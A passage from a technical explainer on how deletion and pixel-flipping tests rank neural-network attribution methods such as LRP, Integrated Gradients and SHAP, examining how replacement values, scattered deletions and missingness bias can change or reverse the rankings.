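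The effect of a deletion is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after it, divided by the distance produced by blanking the whole input. Huang and Chan measure this both when the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text and when the weights are held at their original values. With fixed weights, the output changes mainly because the deleted words no longer supply information, not because attention has moved to other words.

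The Grad-ELLM paper applied the test to Llama and Mistral models on five datasets. With recomputed attention, all methods beat random scores on average on the sufficiency version, but none clearly led. On the comprehensiveness version, the paper's own method had the highest average for both models. For Llama, this lead comes from one dataset, BoolQ, which contains yes/no questions about a passage. Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 there and 0.32 to 0.80 on the other four. Without BoolQ, its average would be 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of plain attention weights. For Mistral, random scores beat every method on a set of short film-review sentences.

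Huang and Chan didn't test LRP. Testing it would require deciding how to handle negative scores, which can't serve as probabilities. Setting them to zero or shifting the whole scale would change what the test measures.

Huang and Chan acknowledge that controlling the number of words also doesn't make the altered texts natural, since the deleted words are still zero vectors. The BoolQ results suggest that this matters. With the Llama model, even random scores reached 1.89, and any value above 1 means that deleting some of the words moved the model's output further than blanking the entire input.

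## Does the value put in place of a deleted input decide which method wins?

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a deletion test has to replace the pixels it deletes. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the pixel-flipping curve with "a placeholder value", which could be zero, an average colour, noise or a blurred copy of the image. The choice changes how far the classifier's output falls and can change which explanation method gets the steepest curve.

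### The linear case

In a linear model f = c + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, replacing the input xᵢ with the value bᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

If bᵢ is zero, the fall in output equals the input's LRP-0 score, provided the constant c keeps its own share. LRP therefore passes a deletion test with zeros on every linear model by construction, so passing is no evidence for the method. With any other replacement value, the fall differs from the score by wᵢbᵢ.

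For example, let f = 2x₁ + x₂ at x = (1, 3). The output is 5 and the LRP scores are 2 and 3, so deletion in LRP order starts with x₂. Suppose x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2.5 in the training data.

| Replacement | Order of deletion | Outputs | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | x₂, then x₁ (LRP) | 5, 2, 0 | 2.67 |
| Zeros | x₁, then x₂ | 5, 3, 0 | 2.33 |
| Averages | x₂, then x₁ (LRP) | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 1.00 |
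| Averages | x₁, then x₂ | 5, 3, 2.5 | 1.50 |

LRP wins when deleted inputs are replaced with zeros and loses when they are replaced with their averages, although the model and the scores are the same. An x₂ of 3 is large compared with 0 but only slightly above its average of 2.5. If the average of x₁ stays at 0, any average of x₂ above 1 makes LRP lose.

Neither comparison is the correct one in general. In the investment example from the first section, zero naturally meant no money invested. For the brightness of a pixel, zero is a convention, and many image networks shift it by first subtracting the training average from every pixel. If we do the same here and write u₂ = x₂ − 2.5, the model becomes f = 2x₁ + u₂ + 2.5. LRP-0 now gives 2 to the first input, 0.5 to the second and 2.5 to the constant. It therefore ranks x₁ first for deletion and wins the test that replaces deleted inputs with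 their averages, because the network now receives those averages as zeros. In a linear model, LRP-0 has this advantage whenever the tester's replacement value is the one the network receives as zero.

### Zero-valued and redundant inputs

Setting an input to zero changes nothing if it was already zero. LRP-0 also gives such an input a score of zero, so the deletion test agrees with the score even if the network relied on that input being zero.

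Let f = 1 + x₁ − 2x₂, where an input is 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper, and take x = (1, 0). The output is 2. Adding ink at x₂ would lower it to 0, while removing the ink at x₁ would lower it only to 1, so x₂ matters more than x₁. LRP-0 nevertheless gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. If deletion sets inputs to 0, a method that ranked x₂ first would change nothing with its first deletion, because x₂ is already 0. Its AOPC would be 0.33, against 0.67 for the LRP order.

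This is why it mattered that Bach and colleagues scaled the pixels of their digit images to run from −1 to 1. In that coding, the same model is f = 0.5 + 0.5v₁ − v₂, and the input is (1, −1). The scores are 0.5 and 1, and flipping v₂ lowers the output by 2. With this scaling, LRP could give a score to the blank left side of a 3, and flipping those pixels could test the score. For the same reason, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström advise against replacing deleted pixels with zeros when images have a black background (*From Flexibility to Manipulation*, 2024).

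Redundant inputs, like "terrible" and "awful" in the film review, cause a different problem. For f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), deleting either one changes nothing. To see what redundancy does to a ranking, add a weak third input:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2x₃

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.2. The table compares three explanations, with zeros as the replacement.

| Ranking, highest first | AOPC, MoRF (larger is better) | AOPC, LeRF (smaller is better) | MoRF minus LeRF |
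|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

The best ranking for the MoRF test puts both redundant inputs at the top, so the output drops early, at the second deletion. For the LeRF test, the best ranking puts one of them at the top and the other at the bottom, which keeps the output high until the last step, but this ranking scores worst on the MoRF test.

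Changing the replacement value reverses the MoRF result again. If all three inputs average 0.5, replacing x₁ and x₂ with their averages leaves them with a sum of 1, so the first term doesn't fall. The best ranking now starts with x₃, which contributed only 0.2 of the original 1.2.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, give an example with one photograph, which a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided it into segments and covered all but one. The probability was still 77% when they painted each covered segment in its own average colour, but fell to 9% when they painted the covered segments black.

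Filling a segment with its own average colour doesn't hide it if its colour is already even. In the linear formula, bᵢ then equals xᵢ, so the score doesn't fall, however large the weight. Colour differences between neighbouring filled segments also preserve outlines, which may be enough for the network to recognise the dog. Smaller segments are harder to hide this way because their colours are more even. Filling segments with black removes the outlines between them, but Sokol and Flach note that black is neutral only if the classifier doesn't treat it as evidence for some class.

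Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested how much the replacement value affects the ranking of methods. They trained a network without biases on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, and deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each of the 10,000 test images. They replaced the pixels either with the dataset's average colour, which this network receives as zero, or with random colours. The methods compared included sensitivity analysis, deep Taylor decomposition, SHAP and gradient times input, which they treat as equivalent to LRP-epsilon for this network. As a control, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network.

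In the MoRF order, when deleted inputs were replaced with the average colour, gradient times input came first, as the linear case would suggest, and sensitivity analysis tied with deep Taylor decomposition. With random colours, SHAP came first and sensitivity analysis did better than deep Taylor decomposition. Random colours average out to a medium grey. If the dataset's average colour is close to that, a linear model's output would fall by nearly the same amount with either replacement, so the change in ranking probably comes from the network's non-linear response to the noise.

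The LeRF rankings were the same for both replacements, but they were the opposite of the MoRF rankings. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. The edge detector is a control that does not use the network, yet it beat every method that uses it except deep Taylor decomposition.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, edge detection gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information. Second, for methods that give negative scores, the LeRF order deletes the most negative pixels first. This should raise the output, but the network already gave 59% of the images a probability above 0.99, so the output could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a probability of at most 0.8, these methods did beat random deletion.

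They also checked whether the test ranks the methods consistently from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings for different images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for the MoRF order with the average colour after 100 deletions. With random colours, it was only 0.22.

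A low alpha could mean that the test is noisy or that different methods suit different images. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing the correct heatmaps. The averages over all 10,000 images had narrow confidence intervals, so the low alpha is mainly a warning against using an average score to choose the heatmap for a single image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied only one network and one task, and that their results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

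They also found that, across images, SHAP's AOPC in the MoRF order correlated with its AOPC in the LeRF order at 0.77. A large AOPC is good in the MoRF order but bad in the LeRF order, so SHAP tended to do well in one test on the same images where it did badly in the other. This is probably because some images lose their label easily whichever pixels change.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) treats the order of deletion and the way of replacing inputs as separate choices, and traces contradictory benchmark results to both. The replacements it considers range from a simple average to parts of the image redrawn by a diffusion model. It proposes combining the MoRF and LeRF results into one measure.

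Subtracting one curve from the other can help if every altered pixel lowers the output by an extra amount d just because it looks odd. After k deletions, both curves have fallen by an extra kd, which cancels in the difference. In the example with redundant inputs, using the difference also leaves a single best ranking, which puts both strong inputs ahead of the weak one.

Combining the orders still can't remove every effect of the replacement value. In the linear example, the LRP order has a difference of +0.33 with zeros and −0.5 with averages, because the two replacements compare the input with different things.

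### A narrow lead and a wide one

Kakati and Puhan (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *MambaLIFT* on two sizes of VMamba, an image network that scans the picture in four directions and updates an internal state as it goes. An earlier method, MambaLRP, adapts LRP to such networks. MambaLIFT instead divides up the difference f(x) − f(x⁰), where x⁰ is a reference image. Kakati and Puhan averaged the heatmaps from four reference images of random noise.

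They measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where a larger area is better. They replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour, which the network again receives as zero.

| Method | VMamba-T (smaller) | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| LRP-0 with a rule for normalisation | 0.94 | 0.88 |
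| Integrated Gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was statistically significant on both networks. Kakati and Puhan repeated the test with the same heatmaps but replaced the deleted pixels with those from a blurred copy of the photograph. The 95% confidence interval for the lead fell from 0.22–0.35 to 0.003–0.118 on the smaller network, and from 0.03–0.16 to between −0.03 and 0.09 on the larger one. They had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.10 as negligible. By that standard, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger one.

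The replacement value therefore decided whether MambaLIFT clearly beat its closest rival. The much wider gap between MambaLIFT and Integrated Gradients with the same noise references stayed at about 1 or more with both replacements.

The linear formula predicts these results poorly. In a linear model, a method does best if its reference equals the replacement value. Here the replacement was the mean colour, but on the smaller network Integrated Gradients scored about six times higher with noise references than with a mean-colour reference. Gradient times input should also have benefited from a replacement of zero, but it scored barely better than chance. One reason may be that Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so strong evidence against the class was also deleted early. Each step also changed a tenth of the pixels, and deep networks are far from linear under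 changes that large.

The choice of reference changed the heatmaps as well as the test results. On 1,000 other photographs, MambaLIFT's heatmaps with a black reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with its heatmaps with a mean-colour reference, although both sets satisfied conservation.

### Choosing settings to favour a method

If the result depends on the settings, a researcher can try several and publish whichever result they prefer. Wickstrøm and colleagues did this deliberately to show how much a researcher can influence the result this way. They compared LRP, sensitivity analysis and KernelSHAP on MNIST digits and three other datasets, using the area under the output curve, where lower is better.

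| Method | MNIST, uniform noise | MNIST, blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

When Wickstrøm and his co-authors replaced the noise with blur, LRP moved from last place to first. The linear formula may explain why. MNIST digits usually have a background of zeros, and LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon score those pixels zero. Noise there can create false strokes that lower the output, which helps sensitivity analysis because that method can rank blank pixels highly. Blur leaves most of the background blank and mainly weakens the strokes, where LRP puts its scores. Wickstrøm's team didn't test this explanation.

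They then searched 18 combinations of settings, all common in published work: three kinds of replacement (normal noise, uniform noise and blur), three numbers of pixels to delete per step, and scores with or without normalisation. In one version of the attack, they picked the settings that gave a single method its best score. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, where lower is better. Part of this improvement probably comes from using fewer steps, because the scores appear to be sums over the steps of the test. Deleting 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 halves the number of steps, and so roughly halves the sum, even if the heatmap is no better.

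In the other version, they used the same settings for all three methods and looked for settings that favoured a chosen method over the other two. This is closer to what readers of a published comparison face. On a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, sensitivity analysis stayed ahead under all the settings they selected, but its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45.

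To keep any single setting from deciding which method wins, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks, with zero being the best. Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and sensitivity analysis 0.41. LRP's narrow lead is weak evidence, partly because the published table contains errors. For example, it lists an average rank of 0.26 with no spread for LRP on ImageNet, but each rank can only be 0, ⅓ or ⅔, so an average with no spread must equal one of those values.

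Averaging makes it harder to hide an unfavourable setting, but researchers still have to choose which settings to include. Two of the three replacements in this study are kinds of noise, so noise counts twice as much as blur. The average rank also depends on which other methods are compared, and the number of tests grows quickly with each added setting. Wickstrøm and his co-authors acknowledge these last two problems and warn that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier.

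Another defence is to fix the protocol before seeing the results. Kakati and Puhan tuned both leading methods on one set of 1,000 photographs and tested them on another. They needed separate sets because tuning had a large effect. On the first set, increasing MambaLRP's γ from 0 to 0.25 raised its score from 1.89 to 3.85. They also named the mean colour as their main replacement in advance, and published the blur results, which weakened their claim. A fixed protocol prevents researchers from choosing the replacement after seeing which method wins, but it doesn't make the mean colour a better replacement than blur.

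Tomsett and colleagues recommend reporting several metrics and checking how each could be tricked. This gives readers more information, but the metrics may measure different things. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports results for SplitLRP, an LRP variant that first divides a network into two parts with only non-negative weights. On the image network VGG16, SplitLRP scored below random on both pixel-flipping measures (0.151 against 0.203, and 1.473 against 1.585; higher is better). It had the best score on a measure of how little the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. A stable heatmap can still mark the wrong pixels, so the stability score doesn't make up for the poor pixel-flipping scores.

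### Training an explainer on the test

Instead of choosing settings that suit a method, researchers can also build a method that suits the test. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a neural network called AHA to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores. (The insertion score adds pixels to a blank or blurred image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures how fast the output rises.)

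Both test scores depend only on the order of the pixels. A tiny change in a heatmap usually doesn't change that order, so the derivative of the test result is zero and training has no direction to follow. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft version of sorting, in which each region of the image can hold fractions of several ranks. If two regions have similar scores, the first might hold 70% of rank one and the second 30%. The first deletion step then blends the first region 70% of the way into the replacement image and the second 30%. The output now changes smoothly with the regions' scores, so training can adjust those scores to make the output fall faster.

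Without safeguards, such an explainer might find scattered pixels that disrupt the classifier's output but contain no real evidence. Schinagl and colleagues guard against this by sorting whole regions, randomly changing the grid's size and position during training, and penalising isolated peaks in the heatmap. They tested the explainer on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ViT-B/16, an image transformer, and averaged the results over three replacements (black, the mean colour and blur).

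| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 |
| AHA, three further training steps per image | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 |

TIS scores the parts of an image by removing groups of tokens. The last column shows average drop, a measure that AHA didn't train on. It multiplies the image by the heatmap, which darkens the low-scoring areas, and records how much of the classifier's output is lost. TIS did best on this measure, while AHA with further training did best on deletion and insertion. On a second transformer, ViT-B/32, AHA with further training also had the smallest average drop, 7.8% against 9.3% for the next best method. The comparison didn't include LRP.

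There is a reasonable case for optimizing an explanation for its deletion score. If a pixel's importance means its effect when deleted, then the order with the best deletion score is the right answer, and searching for it directly is better than hoping that another method will find it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) says that an order found by brute-force search "can also be seen as a valid explanation". Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on two other deletion-based metrics and on a test that compares heatmaps with object outlines. They concede that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality and that both depend on the replacement image.

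But a high deletion score is no longer independent evidence for a method that was trained on that score. For example, suppose the first soft step deletes a fraction m of x₁ and 1 − m of x₂ in the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3). With zeros as the replacement, the output after that step is 2 + m, so training to reduce the output lowers m and ranks x₂ first. With the averages (0, 2.5), the output is 4.5 − 1.5m, so training raises m and ranks x₁ first. Each explainer would get the best possible score with the replacement used in its training and lose to the other explainer with the other replacement.

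## Does the output fall because evidence is gone or because the input looks strange?

Training adjusts a network's weights to give good outputs on the training data, which is a reason to expect good outputs on similar inputs, but not on very different ones. Most training photographs don't have black squares in them, and most training texts don't contain zero vectors in place of words. Distribution shift is the difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it gets later.

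The output may fall during a deletion test because the deleted inputs were evidence for the class or because the network is responding to the unfamiliar holes. The curve records only the combined effect of the two. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 and proposed retraining the network on altered images.

### Two parts of one fall

Let x′ be the altered input, and let f̄ be the network's average output over natural inputs that keep everything the tester left in place but have plausible content in the gaps. The fall in the output then splits into two parts:

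f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f̄] + [f̄ − f(x′)]

The first bracket measures the effect of losing evidence, and the second measures the effect of the strange replacement. Suppose the output falls from 10 to 4. If f̄ is 7, each effect accounts for 3. If f̄ is 4.5, lost evidence accounts for 5.5 of the 6. The tester measures only the 10 and the 4, not f̄, and so can't tell how much of the fall comes from each effect. The second bracket can also be negative, which means the strange input keeps the output higher than the remaining evidence justifies.

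The strangeness of a partly deleted image favours one heatmap method over another only if its effect on the output depends on which parts of the image each method deletes. If it lowered every method's curve by the same amount at each step, the ranking would stay the same. If the effect varied at random from image to image, the test would need more images but wouldn't favour any method.

In a convolutional network, how far the output falls can depend on whether the deleted pixels are next to each other. Deleting a block of 10 × 10 pixels changes the input to a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time at 12 × 12 = 144 positions, while deleting 100 isolated pixels changes it at up to 900. Deleting isolated pixels also creates small edges all over the image. A method that scatters its highest scores may therefore get a steeper curve than one that marks a compact region, even if both found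 equally good evidence.

### Scattered pixels and compact regions

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, looked for this effect with the image network VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation photographs. They deleted pixels by replacing them with either zeros or random noise, in random order or in the order given by one of six explanation methods, which did not include LRP.

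At first, random deletion lowered the output quickly compared with the orders from the explanation methods, and faster than the order from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM enlarges a heatmap from a late layer of the network to the size of the image, so its high scores form smooth blobs. The advantage of random deletion gradually shrank as more pixels were deleted. Among the explanation methods, sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and the related guided backpropagation always did better than the other three. Their top pixels are isolated, like those of a random order, while the top pixels of the other three lie next to each other.

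To separate the effects of scattering and location, Wang and Wang selected the N pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores, with N between 15,000 and 30,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels. They then deleted pixels from this set in random order, so the deletions were scattered but stayed within the area Grad-CAM had marked. This lowered the output faster than both the original Grad-CAM order and a random order over the whole image. The gap with the Grad-CAM order was largest when about half of the N pixels were deleted, and it disappeared once all N were deleted, because both orders had then removed the same pixels.

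A simple calculation fits this pattern. If a share p of the pixels in the region is missing at random, the chance that exactly one of two neighbouring pixels is missing is 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = ½, so the region contains the most artificial edges when half its pixels are missing.

Wang and Wang conclude that the location and the isolation of the deleted pixels both contribute to the fall, though they admit that they couldn't change one without affecting the other. Scattered deletions lowered the output more than contiguous ones. Lost evidence is a poor explanation for this difference, because scattering should preserve more of the evidence. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a person can fill in isolated gaps from what surrounds them, but can't do that for a large hole.

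The LRP tests on photographs were less exposed to this problem because Samek and colleagues replaced whole squares of pixels for every method, although the squares could still lie next to each other or far apart. Their single-pixel result, in which sensitivity analysis beat deconvolution, shouldn't count for much in a comparison with methods that produce smooth heatmaps.

### Integrated Gradients and adversarial examples

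The output can also fall fast because the network is unusually sensitive to the deleted pixels. The 2021 review from the group behind LRP compared LRP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion on two networks, VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. Occlusion scores each patch by how much covering it lowers the output. A simple inpainting algorithm filled the deleted pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts.

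All three methods did much better than a random order. With Integrated Gradients, the output fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off, whereas with LRP and occlusion it fell steadily until the evidence for the class was gone. In the review's example, a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, deleting the 10% of pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients removed most of the network's score for the breed, but the dog still looked almost intact.

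The review concludes that Integrated Gradients had in effect built an adversarial example, an image that a person recognises easily but a network gets wrong. On this account, the method found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern that makes up the dog. The levelling off fits this explanation, since much of the dog had not yet been deleted.

However, AOPC gives the most weight to early falls, so Integrated Gradients would score higher over a short test. In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues took LRP's fast fall as a sign of a good heatmap. The later reviewers consider an even faster fall a fault because the dog is still visible. They may well be right, but their judgement depends on a person looking at the picture, which the deletion test was supposed to make unnecessary. The reviewers also had an interest in the outcome, and their evidence for an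 adversarial effect is mainly one photograph and the shape of the curves.

Integrated Gradients doesn't produce the faster early drop in output in every setting either. On the handwritten 0 that Ancona and colleagues tested, the output fell more slowly at first with Integrated Gradients.

### Missingness bias

Holes in an image can push the network towards particular classes as well as lower the output. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, an image transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches.

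For ResNet-50, the deleted patches were painted black. A transformer turns each patch into a token, so for ViT-S the tokens of the deleted patches were dropped, with no need for a replacement value. The remaining tokens kept their original positions.

When a random half of each image was blacked out, ResNet-50 gave many unrelated photographs the same few labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled one photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword puzzle, so the network was probably using the black patches themselves as evidence. ViT-S kept its original label or chose a plausible one.

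ResNet-50 also changed its labels quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were largely unrelated in meaning to the old ones. Samek and colleagues replaced up to 15.7% of the image in their photograph tests, so this problem may have affected their results less, although they used noise instead of black and tested different networks.

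The bias was much the same with the average colour or with a random colour for each image or each pixel. It was weaker with blur, but blur also leaves some evidence in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell a photograph's label when all of it was blurred. Very large patches also reduced the bias, which fits the argument about isolated pixels.

Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S as well, it degraded more than it did with dropped tokens but still less than ResNet-50.

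Transformers can have this problem too, though. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a larger image transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Across the dataset, the labels shifted towards "healthy" even when the patches avoided the centre of the image, where tumours were most likely to be.

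Sridhar and colleagues measure this bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class c on altered inputs, P′(c), with how often it does so on the originals, P(c):

bias = Σ P′(c) · log(P′(c) / P(c))

If a network labels half of the original scans "healthy" but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the frequencies don't change, the bias is zero. The measure counts some sensible behaviour as bias, such as answering "healthy" after someone has covered the tumour. It can also miss errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of scans switching in each direction.

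The bias matters in practice for deletion tests if it hides differences between heatmaps. Jain and colleagues tested this with LIME, which blacks out random groups of patches, records the outputs and fits a linear model to get a score for each patch. They deleted the patches that scored highest in each of four heatmaps: the network's own, one from the same type of network with a different random start, one from the other type of network, and a random one.

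On ResNet-50, all four heatmaps changed the labels at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own heatmap did best, followed by its twin's, while the ResNet heatmap and the random one had little effect. So on ResNet-50 the test couldn't distinguish a heatmap of the network from random scores. But LIME also blacks out patches to compute its scores, so its ResNet heatmaps may really have been no better than random. LRP computes its scores without deleting anything, and Samek and colleagues found that it clearly beat a random order on convolutional networks, so missingness bias evidently doesn't hide every difference.

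### The same words removed in different ways

An experiment on text separates the two causes more cleanly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same randomly chosen words in five different ways. Because the same words are missing each time, their absence can't explain any difference in accuracy between the five.

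Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, then deleted 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Blocking attention to the deleted words or replacing them with a mask token preserved the most accuracy. On short film-review texts, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when zero vectors replaced the deleted words than when the mask token did. BERT's original training had included mask tokens. Zero vectors may have had less effect in the word-deletion tests of LRP, because Arras and colleagues had trained their networks on texts with some zero vectors.

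However, accuracy can also fall for reasons other than strange input, since a likely replacement word can still change the meaning of a sentence. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model regularly lowered accuracy by more than 10 points compared with the best method, although the resulting texts should look more natural.

### Confident predictions from meaningless remnants

Strange inputs can also keep the output high. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) scored the importance of words with gradient times input. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the network gave the same answer, a procedure they call input reduction.

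One network that answered questions about a paragraph gave the right answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did", the confidence rose to 0.91.

This was typical. Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on three tasks, with a slightly wider search to find the shortest remnants. Questions about paragraphs shrank to an average of 2.27 words, and questions about images to 2.30. In the third task, the network judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, and the second shrank to an average of 1.50 words. Confidence fell slightly on the two text-only tasks and rose on the image task.

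Crowd workers couldn't do the same. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.58 to 31.72 when they got the reduced versions. When other workers chose between a reduced question and one of equal length with random words removed, they preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

Input reduction is close to a deletion test in the LeRF order, except that it recalculates the scores after each step. The output stays high until almost nothing is left, which would count as a sign of a good heatmap. The word "did" also has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, better than the supposed ideal of zero. Neither result means that "did" explains the network's answer to the original question.

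Feng and colleagues say the networks were highly confident because they were never trained to be unsure about nonsense. In another example, the first word removed was "Broncos", the team the question was about. No person could have answered the question without that word, but the network's confidence hardly changed.

Another possible explanation is that the network never relied much on the question, since a paragraph may contain only one phrase that looks like an answer. In that case, the low score for "Broncos" is faithful and the flaw is in the network. Feng and colleagues make this point about the first deletion, but they don't think it explains problems that appear only after several words are gone.

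Image networks behave similarly. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found small sets of pixels that kept networks confident on CIFAR-10 images when the other 95% of each image was masked. People could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels.

This is consistent with the results on missingness bias, because Carter and colleagues searched for pixels that would preserve the prediction, while Jain and colleagues removed patches at random or by salience. The remaining pixels may still contain real statistical evidence about the class, even if they look meaningless to a person. Carter and colleagues also found that the border pixels of ImageNet photographs were enough to train and test a classifier.

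### Do comparisons between methods survive?

Deletion tests use the same replacement value and number of deletions for every method, but each method picks different parts of the input to delete. This weakens the defense that strangeness affects all the methods equally because they face the same altered inputs.

Some evidence suggests that missingness bias depends mainly on how many patches are missing. Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias by applying a linear correction to the network's outputs, leaving the network unchanged. Using a separate correction for each share of missing patches worked better than using one for all. If the bias does depend mainly on how much is missing, it should be similar for every attribution method at a given step of the deletion test.

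But they fitted the corrections to patches deleted at random, not in the order of a heatmap. They also trained each correction to restore the original label, even if the tumour was among the deleted patches, so the correction may hide real losses of evidence. And Wang and Wang held the number of deleted pixels constant and still found that scattering had a large effect.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, give an example in which accounting for how strange the altered images look reverses the ranking of two explanation methods. They trained a second network to estimate how closely each altered image resembled the training data, from 0 for an entirely grey image to 1 for the original. Their measure, Deletion+, multiplies the classifier's probability by this score at every step. They used it to compare RISE, which scores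 pixels by averaging the outputs for randomly masked copies of an image, with their own version, RISE+. Lower values are better in both the ordinary deletion test and Deletion+.

| Dataset and network | Deletion: RISE | Deletion: RISE+ | Deletion+: RISE | Deletion+: RISE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
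| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.083 |
| Pascal VOC, VGG-16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.059 |

On Pascal VOC, RISE scores best on the ordinary test and RISE+ scores best on the adjusted one, Deletion+. The adjustment isn't neutral, because RISE+ uses the same resemblance score to compute its heatmaps. Deletion+ can also favor heatmaps that produce stranger images, because it multiplies the probability by the resemblance score and treats lower results as better. If two heatmaps both leave the probability at 0.5, but their altered images have resemblance scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the results are 0.45 and 0.10, so the heatmap that produced the stranger image gets the better score. The table therefore shows that the ranking depends on how the test treats strange inputs, but not that RISE+ is better.

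Hase and colleagues found a similar reversal on text. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the Anchors method had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary BERT models (11.93 against 20.00, lower is better) but worse sufficiency for models whose training included texts with missing words (30.96 against 27.08). A third method ranked best for both kinds of model, but it had an obvious advantage because it searches directly for the words that give the best test result. As with the choice of replacement value, close rankings are the least reliable.

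### Random order as a control

Deleting inputs in random order is supposed to show how far the output falls when the tester ignores relevance. Subtracting the random-order curve from a heatmap's curve would remove the effect of the input looking strange if both orders produced equally strange inputs.

When a test deletes single pixels, a random order scatters the deletions widely, which often puts smooth heatmaps at a disadvantage in the comparison. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the pattern of gaps left by random removal may itself add information that confuses the model. A compact heatmap that loses to a random order may therefore still have found the right region, as the early lead of random deletion over Grad-CAM suggests. This caution applies less strongly to the finding that sensitivity analysis did worse than random on SUN397, because all orders there deleted squares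 of the same size.

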